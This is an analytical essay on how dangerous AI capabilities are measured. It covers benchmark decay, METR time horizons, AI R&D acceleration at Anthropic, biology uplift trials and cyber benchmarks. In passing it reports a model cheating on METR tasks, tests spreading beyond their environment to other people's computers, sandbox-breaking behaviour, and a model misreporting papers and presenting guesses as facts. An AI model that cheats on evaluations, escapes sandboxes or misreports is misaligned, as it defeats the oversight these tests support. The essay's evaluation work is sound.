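Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark as something that loses value over time, like a machine, and has to be renewed. They write a model's score, s, as

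s = q + ξ + ε/B

q is the model's true ability, ξ is bias, such as the effect of leaked questions, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, or how well its scores separate the best models. Halving B doubles the noise in the scores.

Validity is the sum of what each task contributes:

B = Σ ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Each task has a weight, ω, and a difficulty, θ, and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c and falls as θ moves away from c in either direction, because a task that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish between them. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the task has leaked or developers have trained for it. A task with z at 0.5 contributes half as much as it otherwise would.

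From one period to the next, the benchmark loses a share δ of its validity and gains an amount A from new tasks:

next B = (1 − δ) × B + A

The loss is faster when models improve quickly or the questions leak. The gain depends on money, access to experts and the independence and openness of the organisation running the benchmark. If δ and A stay constant, B settles at A/δ. A benchmark that lost 10% of its validity a month and got no new tasks would lose half its validity in less than seven months. To keep it steady, the builders would have to restore a tenth of its validity every month.

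Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of writing a task rises faster and faster with its difficulty, so keeping a benchmark useful would become more expensive as models improve. They argue for public funding because a private builder would get only part of the benefit of a good public test and so spend too little on it. They recommend keeping the current questions secret while publishing how the organisation chooses and checks them.

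The paper doesn't estimate δ or the cost curve, so readers can't use it to predict how long a particular test will last or what its replacement will cost. Its evidence that experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. People there generally earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the idea that hard evaluation work costs more, but it is weak evidence that the cost keeps accelerating. The data also cover more than benchmark writing.

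The ARC-AGI-3 games cast doubt on the assumption that difficult tasks need elite authors. Members of the public could solve the games, but the best models failed at them at launch. The games stayed difficult for models for less than six months, which supports the idea that benchmarks quickly become outdated.

The model also fits leaderboards better than tests of danger. In the formula, a task far beyond every AI model has almost no value because it can't rank them. But a safety team can use such a task to help rule out a danger as soon as the task is ready, and until AI models begin to pass it.

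### The cost of a month's use

The cost of a danger test per month of informative life is roughly

build cost / (months until models pass − months spent building) + monthly running cost

These figures are illustrative. Suppose models can handle 8-hour tasks when work on a new test begins, and the test stops being informative once they can handle its longest tasks. Writing 50 tasks and their environments costs $1 million, regardless of task length. Human baselines cost another $1 million for 32-hour tasks, and that cost rises in proportion to task length. Building the test takes six months, and testers then spend $40,000 a month running it on four models.

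| Length of the hardest tasks | Build cost | Useful life if ability doubles every 6 months | Cost per useful month | Useful life if ability doubles every 4 months | Cost per useful month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | $2 million | 6 months | $373,000 | 2 months | $1,040,000 |
| 64 hours | $3 million | 12 months | $290,000 | 6 months | $540,000 |
| 128 hours | $5 million | 18 months | $318,000 | 10 months | $540,000 |
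| 256 hours | $9 million | 24 months | $415,000 | 14 months | $683,000 |

When progress is fast, the test that is cheapest to build costs the most for the time it stays useful, because models catch up with it almost immediately. Longer tasks help only up to a point, since each doubling in task length doubles the cost of baselines but keeps the test useful for only one more doubling of model ability. In practice, the longest tasks would probably also take more than six months to prepare, which would make them less worthwhile.

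If ability doubles every four months, finishing the 32-hour test in three months instead of six would cut its cost per useful month from $1,040,000 to $440,000. Halving the build cost but keeping the six-month schedule would cut it only to $540,000. A funder might therefore do better to pay for a standing group of task writers and baseline testers than to assemble a new one for each test.

How capable models are when the work begins matters just as much. If they could already handle 16-hour tasks at that point, and the length of task they could handle doubled every six months, they would catch up with the 32-hour test six months later, just as the builders finished it.

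## Measuring autonomy and the ability to do AI research

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, estimates how long a job an AI agent can do by itself. By spring 2026, the best models had outgrown it because they were improving faster than METR could write longer tasks. Safety teams care about the time horizon because an agent would probably have to work for a long time without help to cause serious harm on its own. They pay particular attention to AI research because a model that did it well could make other dangerous abilities arrive sooner.

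### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. Most are specialists in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task cold, much as a new hire would. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents usually do worse on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

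P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the task's length in human working time, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. METR fits h and β to the agent's results.

Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 32-hour task is about 1.42 doublings longer than 12 hours, so the predicted success rate is

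1 / (1 + e^(0.6 × 1.42)) ≈ 30%

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed four times in five. In this example it is 12 / 2^(ln 4 / 0.6), or about 2.4 hours.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 6 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 30% |

So an agent with a 12-hour horizon would still fail one in five tasks that take a person a long morning.

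The number refers to how long a task takes a person, though people often misread it as how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. People also misread it as meaning that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length, when its chances vary from task to task. According to METR, GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that software can mark.

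When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter but depend on which tasks METR includes. For models since 2023, METR calculated 165 days with its original tasks and 131 days with the larger set it adopted in January 2026. For models since 2024, it calculated 89 days with the larger set.

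### Why it fails above 16 hours

The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but these were still too few to measure Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, precisely. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the set, since none takes more than 30 hours.

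To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, testers need many tasks both shorter and longer than that. With few longer tasks, results on much shorter ones have too much influence. Alexander Barry showed this for METR in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Barry changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success and refitted the curve. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

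Other reasonable choices also made a big difference. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to just over seven hours. Most of the drop came from five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry thought the drop showed how much a few tasks can matter near the limit.

The human times are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's estimates for tasks without a measured time fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though Barry couldn't rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%.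 METR had also just fixed a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Most of these results stay within the original confidence interval, but that is not very reassuring because the interval is so wide. METR could say with some confidence that Opus 4.6 was far ahead of models from a year earlier, whose horizons were one or two hours, but it could not have told a developer whether the model had passed a threshold of, say, 10 or 40 hours.

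On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Cheating made the problem worse in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

### Longer tasks and real work

On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer and others that can't be marked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked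 them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. If that holds more widely, models can't yet relieve the shortage of people who write hard tests.

Even in coding, passing an automatic test is easier than doing the job. In March, METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, according to its *Notes*.

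OpenAI has measured agents on its own research work instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives their estimated success rates when they work alone:

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By these figures, the 50% horizon in October was between two and three hours, while METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, was about 11 hours. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used estimates of how long the work would take people, but the gap is large enough to matter. Results also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

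In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data like these to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

Naam makes a strong case about how capable agents are but a weaker one about how fast they are improving. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so their 50% horizon must have more than doubled in seven months. Applying METR's curve to the four success rates gives roughly two doublings, or one every three and a half months, which is close to METR's recent rate. Four success rates are limited evidence, and reliability may well be improving more slowly, but they give no sign that progress on real work has stalled.

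### Choosing experiments

A time horizon combines many skills. A model might write excellent code and still waste weeks and expensive computing on pointless experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure separately how well models choose experiments. They gave models eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept the problems private to limit contamination.

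The model being tested acts as the researcher. It reads the problem and describes an experiment, but never writes the code. A second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The researcher then decides what to try next. The run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts worked with the same programming agent and had the same limits, but could not use AI to plan or interpret their experiments. At least two tackled each problem, and only the best attempt counted, which makes the human baseline demanding. The main result is a ratio:

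compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs / chip hours the model needs

for reaching the same score. If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because a model's results differed enormously between problems.

Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then. In the same runs, the quality of their final solutions, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. A model that reaches the expert's final score sooner gets a higher multiplier, even if it never beats that score. The three-month figure is therefore good evidence that models waste less computing, but not that their discoveries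 are improving at that pace.

In real research, nobody supplies a reliable score after each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and validation data from two Claude models on four of the problems, and the models' multipliers fell by about half. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems. It also overstates the models' disadvantage relative to people, because the experts still had the scores.

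To look for original ideas, the researchers also had another model classify 540 of the models' submissions. It found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either. About 72% of them combined known methods, and another 8% modified a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, in which case the test can't show whether models are capable of it.

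A clearer weakness in the transcripts is that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The people with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. But an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's, so a lab could afford many more attempts by the model. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it did about as well as Opus 5.5, but at a higher total cost.

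TasteVal doesn't test the decision about which problem is worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for the researchers' agreement with each other. The researchers may be wrong about which proposals would work, a problem TasteVal avoids by running the experiments.

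Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might automate its own development. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They rightly call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that efficiency on eight small problems grows at the same rate as efficiency in a company's largest projects.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

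Another approach is to skip the tasks and measure how much faster a company is making progress. In July, Thomas Kwa made a quick estimate for METR (2026) from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work contribute to output in a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, then output per researcher rises by

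8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa estimated 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. All these figures assume that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when a model can produce lines almost for free. Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up improvement in the company's models by the same factor, because experiments still need computing power and time.

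In November METR published a much more thorough estimate, using internal data that Anthropic let it examine. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They studied computing use, staffing, code output, and benchmark results for released and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

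The main calculation resembles the one Anthropic made for Mythos Preview. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on the company's combined benchmark index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering the other evidence, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

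METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

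The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes alternative analyses that gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

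The period used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR and OpenAI both find models strongest on this kind of work. But the calculation could understate future progress if models take over more of the research.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Those using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual productivity can differ from the company's. If the answers were even roughly right, most of the gain must be lost before it reaches the finished models.

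Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR said that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). That makes it less likely that the team read its estimate into ambiguous data. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published because METR included newer, unreleased models, which the public couldn't test.

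### Where the thresholds stand

These decimals matter because Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

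METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment, and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had apparently been crossed.

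METR's own central figures are less clear-cut than that. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its contribution alone would be

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

which is still short of a doubling. With the ends of the confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, the same sum gives 1.4 and 2.4. So Anthropic could defend its August verdict on the central estimate, and Cotra could be right within the margin of error. The case for calling the threshold crossed is stronger if the total acceleration counts, whatever its cause.

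Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, and promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. McCandlish also defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speedup would help others go faster.

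The August wording is harder to defend than the verdict, because readers of the public report could not have known that the company's estimate was so close to the threshold, or that it might be over it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall. If-then commitments allow a developer to leave a buffer below its thresholds, and a developer that did so would have applied the precaution at an estimate just under two.

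OpenAI gives more weight to how much agents do alone. It reports that people are still central to its research, and its figures support this, since agents fail more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. Yet its researchers value their coding agents enough that the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep them for three months. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development.

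The two companies' evidence is compatible. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speedup there came mainly from AI assisting people, and that AI had made few fully independent contributions so far. A low success rate for agents working alone is therefore weak evidence that research isn't accelerating. A company that used it as its only warning sign could miss a doubling of research speed by people and agents working together.

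## Measuring biological danger

The first tests of biological danger were exam questions, and by 2025 the best models were beating experts on them. Those scores didn't show whether an amateur with a chatbot could do the laboratory work, so researchers began running experiments with people. These experiments measure the danger more directly, but they are slow, and even the largest was too small to determine whether AI had helped.

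### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, released LAB-Bench in July 2024 with money from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for proposals. The benchmark has about 2,400 multiple-choice questions on everyday biology research tasks, such as finding a result in a paper, reading a figure, using a database and working out why a procedure failed. The US government's AI safety institute used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Anthropic included it in the 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic couldn't rule out from those tests that the model would significantly help someone make a weapon, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

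Models caught up with experts on parts of LAB-Bench in about a year. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which leading models beat experts on benchmarks of protocol development, troubleshooting and biological knowledge.

*LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, asks for open-ended answers and often requires the model to find or read a file first. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the matching parts of the original, so the original's more convenient format accounted for some of the earlier scores.

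Even a harder question set tests the model without its user. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Experts average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Such a score is still poor evidence that the model could help a beginner complete months of lab work.

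One intermediate approach is to give the questions to people who can use a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this with LAB-Bench, the virology test and six other benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on the written questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds took the programming tasks, usually one each. This design can show whether beginners get good answers from a model, but not whether they could carry them out in a lab.

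### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares people who do a task with AI to people who do it without AI. Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random, so that any difference in skill or motivation between the groups is due to chance. The control group normally has internet access, because an attacker without AI would still have a search engine. The researchers also choose the main outcome in advance, so that they can't measure many outcomes and report whichever one favoured AI.

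The study also needs enough statistical power, which depends on how many people take part and how many succeed. If almost everyone in both groups fails, even a large benefit from AI may look like luck.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran the largest published trial of this kind in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no lab experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models.

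Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus: measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They got a fully equipped lab and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who marked the samples didn't know which group each came from.

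The main outcome was completing the middle three tasks. Four people in the AI group managed it (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is

(4 / 77) / (5 / 76) ≈ 0.79

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

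How big would the trial have to be? A standard approximation for the number of people in each group, with a 90% chance of detecting the effect and a one-sided 5% test, is

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, n is about 350. That means 700 people spending 156 hours each, or nearly 110,000 hours of supervised lab time.

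The other results suggest that AI may help modestly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

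The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the early ones. But counting steps gets more information from the same participants, and it would probably be a better main outcome for the next trial than whether they complete the whole sequence.

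Participants' accounts help explain why strong benchmark scores didn't carry over to the lab. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people with AI thought less of its help, while those without it grew more convinced that they were missing out. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task. Using them more didn't predict success at growing cells, so getting beginners to use a model more may not be enough.

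The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a lab, or join the tasks into one continuous project. It may also have understated how much AI could help someone more practised at using it.

The trial was also slow to produce results. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The participants had mostly used models such as Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available to them only partway through. Some of the delay is unavoidable, since cells take days to grow and beginners take weeks to learn. The result is still a useful baseline for later trials, but a developer can't wait eight months for results on a model it wants to release next week.

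### Trials on paper

Developers save time by having people write a plan instead of carrying it out. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 kinds of critical failure, any of which would ruin the procedure.

The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who used the older Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of only six people with internet access. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, though, and Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 in five runs without a human partner, so the biologists don't seem to have added much.

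Groups this small produce odd results. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group using its successor, though they had four days instead of three to spend their 16 hours. Even a perfect protocol wouldn't show that its author could follow it, and Anthropic notes that the procedure is hard for experts too.

### Expert exercises

In another kind of test, specialists work with the model and judge how much it contributed. Anthropic's scale runs from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers insights few experts could provide. In September, the biologists' median score for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two of the three chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. With only three judges, the result depends heavily on who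 is chosen.

Anthropic also runs team exercises with an outside group, Frontier Design. The tasks are beneficial, so nobody has to design a weapon. In June, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team with one. Anthropic called this result its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might be near the company's second biological threshold. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

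If specialist knowledge made no difference, there would be a one-in-five chance of at least two non-specialist teams finishing ahead of all three specialist teams. The result is therefore consistent with the model having closed the gap between specialists and non-specialists. But no teams worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how big the gap was before. In September, with five teams using the newer Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

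Anthropic's November system card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders thought the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, so by that estimate Mythos 5.2 saved them about 13 days. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they couldn't have completed the task in the time allowed without it.

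Those answers are opinions about something the participants never tried, and only a control group could check them. The working-day estimates have a similar weakness. By those estimates, the older Mythos 5 saved far more time in June than Mythos 5.2 did in November, presumably because the tasks differed.

By contrast, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers with only a shallow connection to the problem or overrating the novelty of a small change to existing work. A plan can take weeks to write and still be unlikely to work. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so some of the low scores may reflect poor elicitation.

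### The second threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. As a precaution, Anthropic treats its strongest models as if they had reached it.

CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached this level. It explained its reasoning most fully in the September card for Mythos 5.1. That model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, went along with weak plans, sometimes misreported what papers had found, and presented guesses as firm figures. Users needed expertise to catch these mistakes, which seriously limits the model's ability to stand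 in for an expert.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2 but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher numbers would have changed its mind. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time the company judges that the improvement isn't enough. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

In April, Anthropic said it would treat a score of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of plausible CB-2 ability. As of September, no expert had given any model a 4, which supports the company's verdicts. But the April threshold was only a signal, and the June and September cards set no thresholds for the human exercises. They do set thresholds for automated tests of biological design. Models have passed several of these, but Anthropic calls the tests necessary and not sufficient.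 The objection is therefore mostly right, since no published score would have settled the question.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold. In April, CB-2 meant significantly helping, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help because they made people more productive. By June it had adopted the current wording, which requires less damage but much more help. The change makes sense because the company wasn't worried about a general boost to productivity. But it also means that a developer rewrote a threshold its models had arguably met, which if-then commitments were supposed to prevent.

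Anthropic could set a firmer rule by saying in advance, for instance, that it would treat CB-2 as crossed if non-specialists with the model matched specialists without it and graders rated their plans at least 7 out of 10 for feasibility. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, and the exercise would need a group without the model, but outsiders could then check Anthropic's conclusion.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September card, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of CB-2. It objects that the decision may have rested on the judgment of fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of its biological conclusions, although it had arranged one for autonomy. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)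 lists Frontier Design among the outside testers. Outside testers can run a useful exercise without reviewing the conclusions the developer draws from it.

Anthropic has added protections without waiting for a model to cross CB-2. Since June it has restricted advanced biology in Fable, the public version of each Mythos model, and vetted researchers can apply to use Mythos itself. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this practice explicit by keeping the two thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks to making a weapon. The team exercises would suit these levels better than they suit CB-2, because they can show that a model saves specialists time long before it can replace them.

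## Measuring cyber danger

Testing a model's hacking ability is simpler than testing its biological danger, because the model can carry out the attack on a practice machine and software can check whether it worked. But models have quickly become too capable for these tests. Since 2024, testers have moved from puzzles to real software and then to simulated company networks. In mid-2026, several tests spread beyond the test environment to other people's computers.

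### Cybench

Security specialists train on capture-the-flag puzzles, where they find and use a weakness in a program or website to retrieve hidden text. New competitions every year give AI testers more tasks that software can mark.

*Cybench* (2024), by Zhang, Perry and colleagues at Stanford University, uses 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the work through its 2023 call. The team wrote a solution for every puzzle to prove that it was solvable, and divided puzzles into smaller questions so that a model could earn partial credit.

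The human baselines were free because competitions record how long the first team takes to solve each puzzle. Those times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Most professionals would need longer, but the times predicted the models' results well. In 2024, the models succeeded in most attempts at puzzles that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less. Without hints, none of the eight models solved one that had taken longer.

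Cybench was also public, so anyone could run it. The US government's AI safety institute used it to test OpenAI's o1 before release. By 2026 models were scoring 100%, and Anthropic said the benchmark was no longer informative.

Some of that rise may come from contamination. Zhang and colleagues chose recent puzzles, nearly half of them published after the training cutoffs of most of the models they tested, but later models could have trained on all of them. Still, models also improved a lot on the UK AI Security Institute's own puzzles, so most of the progress on Cybench was probably real. In April 2025, no model could complete any of the Institute's expert-level puzzles. A year later, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on them and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

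### Finding flaws and building exploits

Somebody plants the weakness in a puzzle, but an attacker of real software has to find a flaw that the developers missed. The attacker then has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as run the attacker's own commands. A model can be good at finding flaws and poor at writing exploits, or the reverse.

Several newer benchmarks test the second job by giving the model a description of a real, known flaw. CyberGym only requires the model to crash the program. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and gives marks for 16 stages up to full control. ExploitGym covers almost 900 flaws in several kinds of software and gives no partial credit.

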